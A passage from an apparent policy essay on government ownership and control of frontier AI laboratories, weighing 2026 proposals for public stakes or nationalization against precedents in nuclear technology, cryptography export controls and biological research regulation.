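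Altman's remarks about the government's role in AI are hard to reconcile. He has said that AGI might be better as a government project. In late 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal rescue funds, he said that if the company's bets went wrong, the market should deal with it, not the government. Yet at about the same time, OpenAI was asking the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees for the wider industry. He has consistently favored the government having a financial interest in AI but little control over OpenAI.

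The July reports said the talks were at an early stage, and people familiar with the talks thought a deal might require an act of Congress. No other laboratory had publicly agreed to take part. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the 5 percent stake only as something Altman had reportedly discussed in July.

### Nationalizing laboratories that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. The companies' models are expensive to train and out of date within months, and free models from China and elsewhere are only slightly behind. Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in only if investors give up on the companies. It would then turn their research arms into national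 laboratories under congressional oversight and their data centers into regulated utilities, like waterworks. Ackerman would not wait for the companies to fail.

Of all the 2026 proposals, Schneier and Sanders's best fits the American record, since the government took over AIG and General Motors because they were failing. It also avoids the largest practical obstacle, the price, because the owners of a bankrupt laboratory could not demand $900 billion for it. But AIG and General Motors went back to private investors, whereas Schneier and Sanders want permanent public ownership. They cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries with public AI laboratories, none of which builds frontier models.

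Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels, which is a serious weakness in their plan. They accept that some employees would leave. If jhallard is right about how much of a laboratory's value lies in what its staff know, the public might end up with aging models and high electricity costs. That could be tolerable given their goal, since they want useful, open models and have no interest in winning a race to AGI.

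The condition for their plan had not been met. OpenAI's documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, but in June Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue approaching $47 billion.

The Tennessee Valley Authority is another precedent for public ownership, and it did not begin with a failing company. Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a federal dam and factories on the Tennessee River in the 1920s, and in 1933 it created the Authority, a public corporation that sold cheap electricity. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports that advocates now want similar public involvement in computing power and data. This would not require nationalizing the private laboratories, which could operate alongside a public supplier of compute.

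### The objections of Sacks and Thierer

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in June that the laboratories had brought trouble on themselves by frightening people with predictions of mass unemployment, and that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks opposed the proposal because he expected government-owned AI to rewrite history, watch Americans on a huge scale and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He warned that the United States might beat China in AI but end up with China's methods of social control.

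In an R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer objects to government ownership of AI mainly on economic grounds. He argues that a society finds out which ideas work through competition between firms, and that a government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He rejects small stakes as well as outright ownership because both assume that AI is too important to leave to the market. To share wealth or reduce danger, he would use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

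Both objections are strong against a fund with half the votes but weaker against a 5 percent stake without votes, which would give officials no formal say over a model's answers or a company's research. A government can pressure a company without owning any of it. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, and CBS News credits the White House with an instrumental role. Sacks's fears about surveillance and censorship therefore apply to any government with enough leverage over the laboratories, and limits on how officials may use AI would address those fears more directly than a ban on government shareholding.

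Thierer's alternative, a tax on profits, has the practical advantage of raising money when companies do well and costing the public nothing when they fail, whereas a shareholder bears part of the loss. Masnick asks who would protect the public if AI valuations dropped. Supporters of a stake can answer that shares gain value long before a company reports taxable profit, which matters for laboratories that may lose money for years.

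### The state as owner, customer and regulator

A government that owned part of a laboratory would also buy its products and decide whether it could release or export its models. The larger the government's stake, the more it would distort those decisions. If regulators held back a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, a trivial sum for the Treasury. If the value of the whole industry fell by 10 percent, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and each American's yearly dividend would drop by around $100, a loss few politicians would ignore before an election.

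The conflict extends to bailouts. In 2008 the government saved companies partly because so much depended on them, and The Decoder describes the worry that public shares would create the same pressure to save an AI company. Sanders's ban on bailouts is meant to prevent this, but a later Congress could repeal it.

Kalash would separate the roles by placing the shares in a ring-fenced fund that no ministry regulating or buying AI could run. The fund would have few or no votes, and any board members would be independent and responsible only for its finances. The company would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue. These rules would reduce the conflict considerably, but they would also remove most of what Senator Sanders wants from public ownership, because the fund could not stop a dangerous project.

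A golden share is more precise because it carries a veto over named decisions and little or no claim on profits. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can use it to block plant closures, among other things. A golden share in a laboratory could let the government block the release of a model or the transfer of its weights abroad, without giving it a financial reason to favor the company. Whoever is president would still control the veto, and no one has proposed rules for how a president should use it.

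The existing holdings have few such safeguards. An Nvidia stake would make the government part owner of a company whose exports it restricts, and Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Some Democrats in Congress have already requested documents on several of the mining deals, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute expects the party to investigate the stakes once it controls Congress.

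## Nuclear technology: the fullest case of state control

The US government has controlled nuclear technology more completely than any other American technology. It paid for nearly all the work on the atomic bomb and owned the factories, so it never had to take the bomb away from a company. After the war, it banned private ownership of fissile material. The government built up this control between 1940 and 1946, and gave up some of it in 1954.

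### Physicists try to keep a secret

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction of splitting atoms might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged his colleagues to stop publishing. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official account of the bomb project, leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, apparently because one American letter had already gone to a journal, and open publication continued for about another year.

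In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published about uranium. According to Physics Today, it took more than a year from the first attempt for self-censorship to become fairly complete. The censorship seems to have hindered the German project. Szilard and Enrico Fermi withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and could therefore serve as a cheap reactor material. A German measurement suggested the opposite, and the German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead.

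But the lack of published research was also a clue that secret work was under way. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new, nonsecret research to print that it had become a monthly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### A state project run by companies

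In 1942 the Army took charge of the work, now called the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, and at its peak in 1944 it employed roughly 125,000 people. More than 90 percent of the money went into building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and less than 10 percent into the weapons themselves.

The government owned the factories, but private contractors built and ran most of them. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects for AI would therefore resemble the Manhattan Project more than he suggests. The main difference is that DuPont had no reactor business before the Army hired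 it, whereas the AI laboratories already have models, customers and investors.

Levin and Maas (*Roadmap to a Roadmap*, 2020) ask when a government would start a project of this size for AI. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each took about 0.4 percent of American economic output at their peak, or roughly $80 billion a year in 2020 terms. Spending on this scale helps only after scientists have divided a problem into tasks that many engineers can work on at once. Spending even 40 percent of economic output in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb within three years, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had a list of tasks, such as separating the two kinds of uranium atom.

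Levin and Maas expected governments to become interested in a crash program once AGI reached the same stage. They also thought private companies could not spend this much, but technology companies have since spent far more on data centers. If a clear route to AGI appears, a government will therefore probably find private companies already following it.

### The monopoly of 1946

After the war Congress had to decide who would run the factories. The Army supported a bill that gave officers a large role, but many of the project's scientists campaigned for civilian control and won. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed that August, gave a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the plants, the laboratories and the bombs. Nobody else could own fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction. The Act also revoked patents on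 inventions useful only for making such material or for weapons, and promised the inventors compensation.

The scientists did less well on secrecy. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a section of an early version of the bill, titled "Dissemination of Information", called for releasing nuclear research as freely as policy allowed. In February 1946 the press reported that a Soviet spy ring had been working in Canada. By August the section had become "Control of Information". It created a category called restricted data, which the historian Alex Wellerstein calls "new and sweeping" in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power, except data the Commission chose to release.

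Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because they are secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen works them out at home. Other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI, and an engineer at Larkfield, the imaginary laboratory, thought of a better way to train models in her spare time. Her idea would immediately be a state secret, and she could commit a crime by describing it to a friend at another company.

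The Act also separated possession of the bombs from the decision to use them. At first the civilian commission held the weapons. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of them, but it could not use them without the president's authority, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A government could similarly have one body hold a model's weights and require another to authorize their release.

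### Private companies return

Eight years later, Congress ended the state monopoly on nuclear power. President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of the atom at home and abroad, and American companies wanted to build power plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own and run reactors, but a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it, and the Commission could revoke either. Weapons stayed under state control, and the government kept title to the reactor fuel until 1964.

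Few companies came forward at first, partly because a single accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress capped their total liability for an accident at $560 million and promised that the government would cover $500 million of it. The Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics thought it favored promotion, and in 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

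### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the design was restricted data regardless of how he had learned it.

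Judge Robert Warren granted the order in March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

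No higher court has decided whether the government can enforce the born-secret rule against someone who uses only public sources, so it is unclear whether a similar law for AI would be constitutional. Such a law might also do less good, because a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and a weapons factory to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run it.

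### Why the Baruch Plan failed

US officials knew that American law could not stop other countries from building the bomb. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the others who wrote it thought inspections alone would not work. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. Forethought's plan to put half of an AI project's data centers outside the United States relies on the same idea.

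Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN that June. Baruch made it harsher by adding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. The Soviet Union replied with a plan under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months and every country would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

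Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy probably would not have saved it. Stalin was already committed to a Soviet bomb. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin considered that too dangerous.

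Many American officials also saw little need for a deal, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium ore and could not quickly learn to use its low-grade ore.

A US-China agreement on AI would face much the same problem over who moves first. If inspectors began by counting China's chips, American officials would learn how far China lagged behind the United States and could then abandon the agreement.

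### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had much less power than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. It promoted civilian nuclear power and checked that countries did not divert material to weapons, but it did not own mines or reactors. Its inspections became far more important under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and now has about 190 members.

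The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others get any and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

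Inspectors audit a country's nuclear material. The country declares how much it has and where, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, so even small percentage errors matter at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can account for 99 percent of it, the remaining 80 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs.

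After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while its declared sites passed inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then drew up an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. The IAEA cannot punish violations, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

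In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but many countries that could have built a bomb also had American protection, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programs. Kennedy was also describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so his figure is a poor baseline for measuring the treaty's success.

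Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work appears in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that the treaty became possible because the superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. By contrast, Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve an American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

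OpenAI's leaders called for an IAEA-like body for AI in 2023, and The Cairo Review reports that the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the model again in 2026, this time for a system that might include China. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that most of those discussing an IAEA for AI stress its limits. Software changes faster and spreads more easily than uranium, companies do much of the research, and governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. But one study in the review argues that inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips and if governments developed the methods in advance.

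### What made control possible

Four features of nuclear technology made state control much easier, and frontier AI shares them only in part.

A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and separating it was the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project. A state that controls this material can tolerate some leaks of knowledge. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and many proposals for controlling AI depend on how similar the two are.

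Nuclear plants are also large and hard to disguise, and nuclear tests are hard to hide. One uranium building at Oak Ridge was half a mile long, and American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from its radioactive dust. Frontier data centers are just as conspicuous, but from outside, one used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. AI development also has no equivalent of a test explosion that other countries can detect.

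Because the state financed the bomb from early on, Congress could create a government monopoly in 1946 without buying out any large companies. It had to compensate almost no one except patent holders. Taking over one leading AI laboratory could now cost $900 billion, and its owners would have allies in Congress as well as lawyers.

Nuclear energy had almost no civilian market in 1946, so the state monopoly deprived few people of anything they were using. Once a market seemed close, Congress let companies in. AI already has a very large market, and a state monopoly would take away products that people and businesses use every day. The licensing system of 1954 therefore seems to me a better guide to American AI policy than the monopoly of 1946, although even that system did not have to be imposed on an existing industry.

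Zaidi and Dafoe also note a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that could make governments keener to control AI. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add little to its security. Nobody has found a similar point for AI, so a government might never feel it has enough.

### Are chips like uranium?

Sastry and colleagues compared chips with uranium because both are essential physical inputs that come from few suppliers. But Hatz notes that they saw limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a trained model's weights and run the model on far fewer chips than training required. However, chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in the pipes of a processing plant, since each one can carry a serial number.

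Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. A limit on chips that prevents a dangerous model today may therefore fail to prevent an equally capable one in a few years.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison altogether. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had likened selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in April 2026, Huang called it "lunacy", and he called Patel's own comparison with enriched uranium "lousy". At Stanford he called comparing his chips to atomic bombs stupid (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*). In September he also dismissed worries about AI's existential threat as a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO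 Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

Huang mainly argues that China already has enough chips. It makes its own, and it has enough electricity to compensate for their lower quality by connecting more of them. Cutting off sales would therefore deprive American companies of a huge market without stopping anything. He also told Patel that the same reasoning would justify restricting ordinary processors, memory chips or even electricity. He thinks talks with Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for would do more for safety.

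Patel replied that by some estimates China can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. More chips would let China train better models and run more copies of them, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. If American laboratories reach a dangerous capability first, even by a few months, companies have time to repair their software before an attacker has the same capability.

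Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, but governments also control reactor fuel, which is not a bomb either. His point about supply is stronger. Groves was sure that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium it needed, but it had enough within a few years. Officials who now count on a Chinese shortage of chips could make the same mistake.

But the claim that China has "enough" chips fits uranium better than it fits computing. A country with 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium can build a bomb, so an embargo that lets this much through has failed. Computing power has no such threshold, and a country with a tenth as much as its rival can still do a great deal, but it will probably train its best models later and run fewer copies of them. An export control on chips can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete, provided that the benefit of the delay outweighs the control's drawbacks. Huang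 and Amodei both have commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

### How much one extreme case can support

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They rely less on the outcome than on how people behaved. On that basis, the case shows that Congress will accept a peacetime state monopoly, and secrecy rules that go far beyond ordinary law, when a technology frightens it and few people stand to lose money. It also shows how easily officials overestimate a technological lead.

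The nuclear precedent does not show how likely states are to control AI in the same way, because nuclear weapons are the technology that states have controlled most tightly. American officials also tried to restrict encryption, and it largely escaped their control. Congress also acted in 1946, only a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. The dangers of AI may never be demonstrated so clearly, or that may happen only after companies have spread the technology around the world.

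All nine nuclear states, not just the United States, built their bombs through government programs, and none took over a private industry that had already built the weapon. Their history is good evidence that governments keep control of weapons they have developed themselves, but it provides very little evidence about whether governments would seize a technology that private companies developed first.

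## Cryptography and biology: controls that were partial or gave way

The US government once controlled cryptography almost as firmly as it controlled nuclear weapons, but it lost most of that control within about 25 years. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most of the country's cryptographers and classified their work. The government never had a comparable monopoly on biology. University scientists did much of the research with federal grants, so the government controlled it mainly through conditions on those grants.

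### Researchers publish what the NSA wanted secret

With a traditional cipher, the sender and the receiver must share a secret key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the private key can unscramble it. British intelligence had discovered the method a few years earlier and kept it secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman still found it independently.

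In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with several papers on encryption. He warned that publishing such work could break arms export rules. The institute went ahead with the conference, and faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would defend them in court if necessary. The government took no action. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, treats the letter as part of an NSA campaign against open research. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied this, and according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), he cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

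In 1978, the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act against two inventors outside the government. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, had designed an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and his partners had built a voice scrambler for citizens band and marine radios. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes how Nicolai's group waited nearly six months for a patent and then received a secrecy order with no explanation of who had requested it or why. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, the press covered both cases, and the NSA withdrew both orders within months.

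Asking for cooperation worked better. In 1981 a committee of the American Council on Education rejected compulsory review of cryptography papers but proposed that researchers voluntarily send them to the NSA before publication. Many did, and the agency suggested changes to fewer than 10 percent of the papers. But the NSA could not stop a paper that someone was determined to publish. When it asked Xerox to suppress a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, the company agreed, but a copy leaked through one of the paper's reviewers and the NSA dropped its request.

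### Weak codes for export

The government had more success with products. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a license to sell it abroad, though Americans could use any encryption at home. In the early 1990s officials readily approved exports of mass-market software only when its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the official American standard, with 56-bit keys, had 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try every 56-bit key in about nine days and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

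These rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, because many companies sold the weak version of a product everywhere rather than develop two. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models had a similar side effect on American customers.

Software that people gave away was harder to control. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors began investigating him in 1993 for possibly violating the export rules and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so anyone could take a copy abroad and scan the pages into a computer.

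In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption but let the government decrypt calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authorization could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary, and the government offered easier export licenses to companies that adopted it. Of 320 public comments, all but two were negative. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a phone that American officials could tap, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while disabling the government's access. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market. According to Leung, everyone else bought fewer than 8,000. A second version, in which private companies would hold the keys, did little better.

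### The Bernstein case and the retreat of 1996–2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995. A federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials could delay a decision indefinitely and applicants could not appeal to a court. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one.

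The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein got much of what he wanted, but his case left no binding appeals court precedent. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

The government relaxed the controls in three steps:

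- **1996.** It moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- **1998.** It dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let American companies send stronger ones to their foreign subsidiaries.
- **2000.** It let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

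### Why the controls gave way

Encryption requires no scarce material like enriched uranium, so once a method was in a journal, a competent programmer anywhere could implement it on an ordinary computer. That alone might not have ended the controls, since a government can still restrict what large companies sell. But by the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption, and software companies were complaining to Congress that they were losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

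They could also point to foreign competitors. In the mid-1990s the industry counted 210 encryption products made abroad and 288 made in the United States. In 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design as its new official encryption standard.

The market probably did more than the courts to loosen export controls on encryption. The administration announced the first relaxation in October 1996, two months before a judge struck down the licensing rules in the Bernstein case. Still, the case made the remaining controls riskier to defend, since a final defeat might have limited the government's power over other kinds of software.

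The controls did achieve something. The FBI, which favored them, claimed only that they may have slowed the spread of encryption, but a delay of several years is valuable to an agency that reads foreign messages. The NSA also worked secretly to weaken commercial products and technical standards, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

Once its weights are public, an AI model could spread much as PGP did, though running a large model takes more than an ordinary computer.

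### Biologists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, usually inside bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to wait. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They could not enforce the request, but laboratories appear to have complied.

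In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to match precautions to risk. A low-risk experiment could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while a riskier one needed sealed equipment, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would remain off limits. The organizers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

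The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were binding on scientists with NIH funding, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was less trusting and held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for more than six months. Congress considered over a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none.

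The NIH soon loosened the guidelines. Experiments produced no sign of the feared epidemics, and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to escape and spread. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA work. Companies had also found a market for human insulin, which bacteria were making by 1978 and regulators approved for sale in 1982. Critics reasonably complained that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules, much as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. In this case, though, the evidence supported relaxing them.

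The guidelines were still in force in 2026, but NIH planned to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering research with disease-causing microbes and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. It would apply to all such laboratory work at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else pays for the experiment.

### Gain-of-function research: from a pause to a ban

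In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Research like this, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, is called gain-of-function. Supporters hoped it would help them recognize dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for a year, and the Dutch government made its team get an export license before publishing.

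In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments, but only a few projects went through it.

Covid revived the dispute, because some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. A stricter Biden administration policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials missed that deadline.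 Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent body reviews the experiment before an agency can fund it. Scientists who unexpectedly find themselves doing banned work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years.

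The policy has much less force over private research. An institution that takes federal money must report risky work that others pay for, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A company funded by venture capital could therefore carry out an experiment that the government refuses to support, unless another law forbids it. According to a footnote, a complete ban would need legislation. The policy also generally leaves out purely computational work, including software that designs new microbes, until someone proposes to make one of the microbes.

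Scientists still disagree about what will be lost because of the ban. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in August 2026 that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replies that they confuse ordinary experiments with dangerous ones, and challenges them to name a vaccine, drug or test that the dangerous experiments helped to develop. The distinction may be hard to apply, because nobody can be sure beforehand what a mutation will do. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for making it. Rules on training AI models face the same difficulty, since developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do.

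### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had ended its program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines. The program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

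In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the plant. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

Inspections might not have caught it, since a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies. Stalin had raised a similar objection to inspections under the Baruch Plan.

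The voluntary pause of 1974 held better than a binding treaty, but it also demanded far less. Biologists gave up some experiments for a few months and trusted their colleagues to do the same, whereas the treaty required a superpower to give up a weapon permanently while suspecting that its enemy was cheating.

### What the comparative studies found

Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis compares three technologies in the United States and applies the results to AI. She looked for technologies with great economic value, importance for national security and many uses. From seven candidates, she chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because it scored low on range of uses.

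Leung's model follows three groups (the state, companies and researchers) as a technology matures. The government usually pays for the early research, companies then overtake it, and officials come to depend on commercial products. As officials lose control of the technology, they try harder to stop it from spreading abroad, often through export controls. All three cases fitted this part of the model well. Leung had also expected companies to face a public backlash for selling to the government, but she found one only in cryptography.

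In 2019 Leung predicted that AI companies would face more laws and more pressure to serve national defense, and that researchers would lose influence. She also predicted that the state would become more willing and more able to control AI, for instance through export controls. The chip restrictions of 2022 and the order to Anthropic in 2026 fit that last prediction. But she had refined her model while studying the historical cases, so its fit with them is not an independent test. The cryptography case also shows that a government can become more determined to control a technology but less able to do so.

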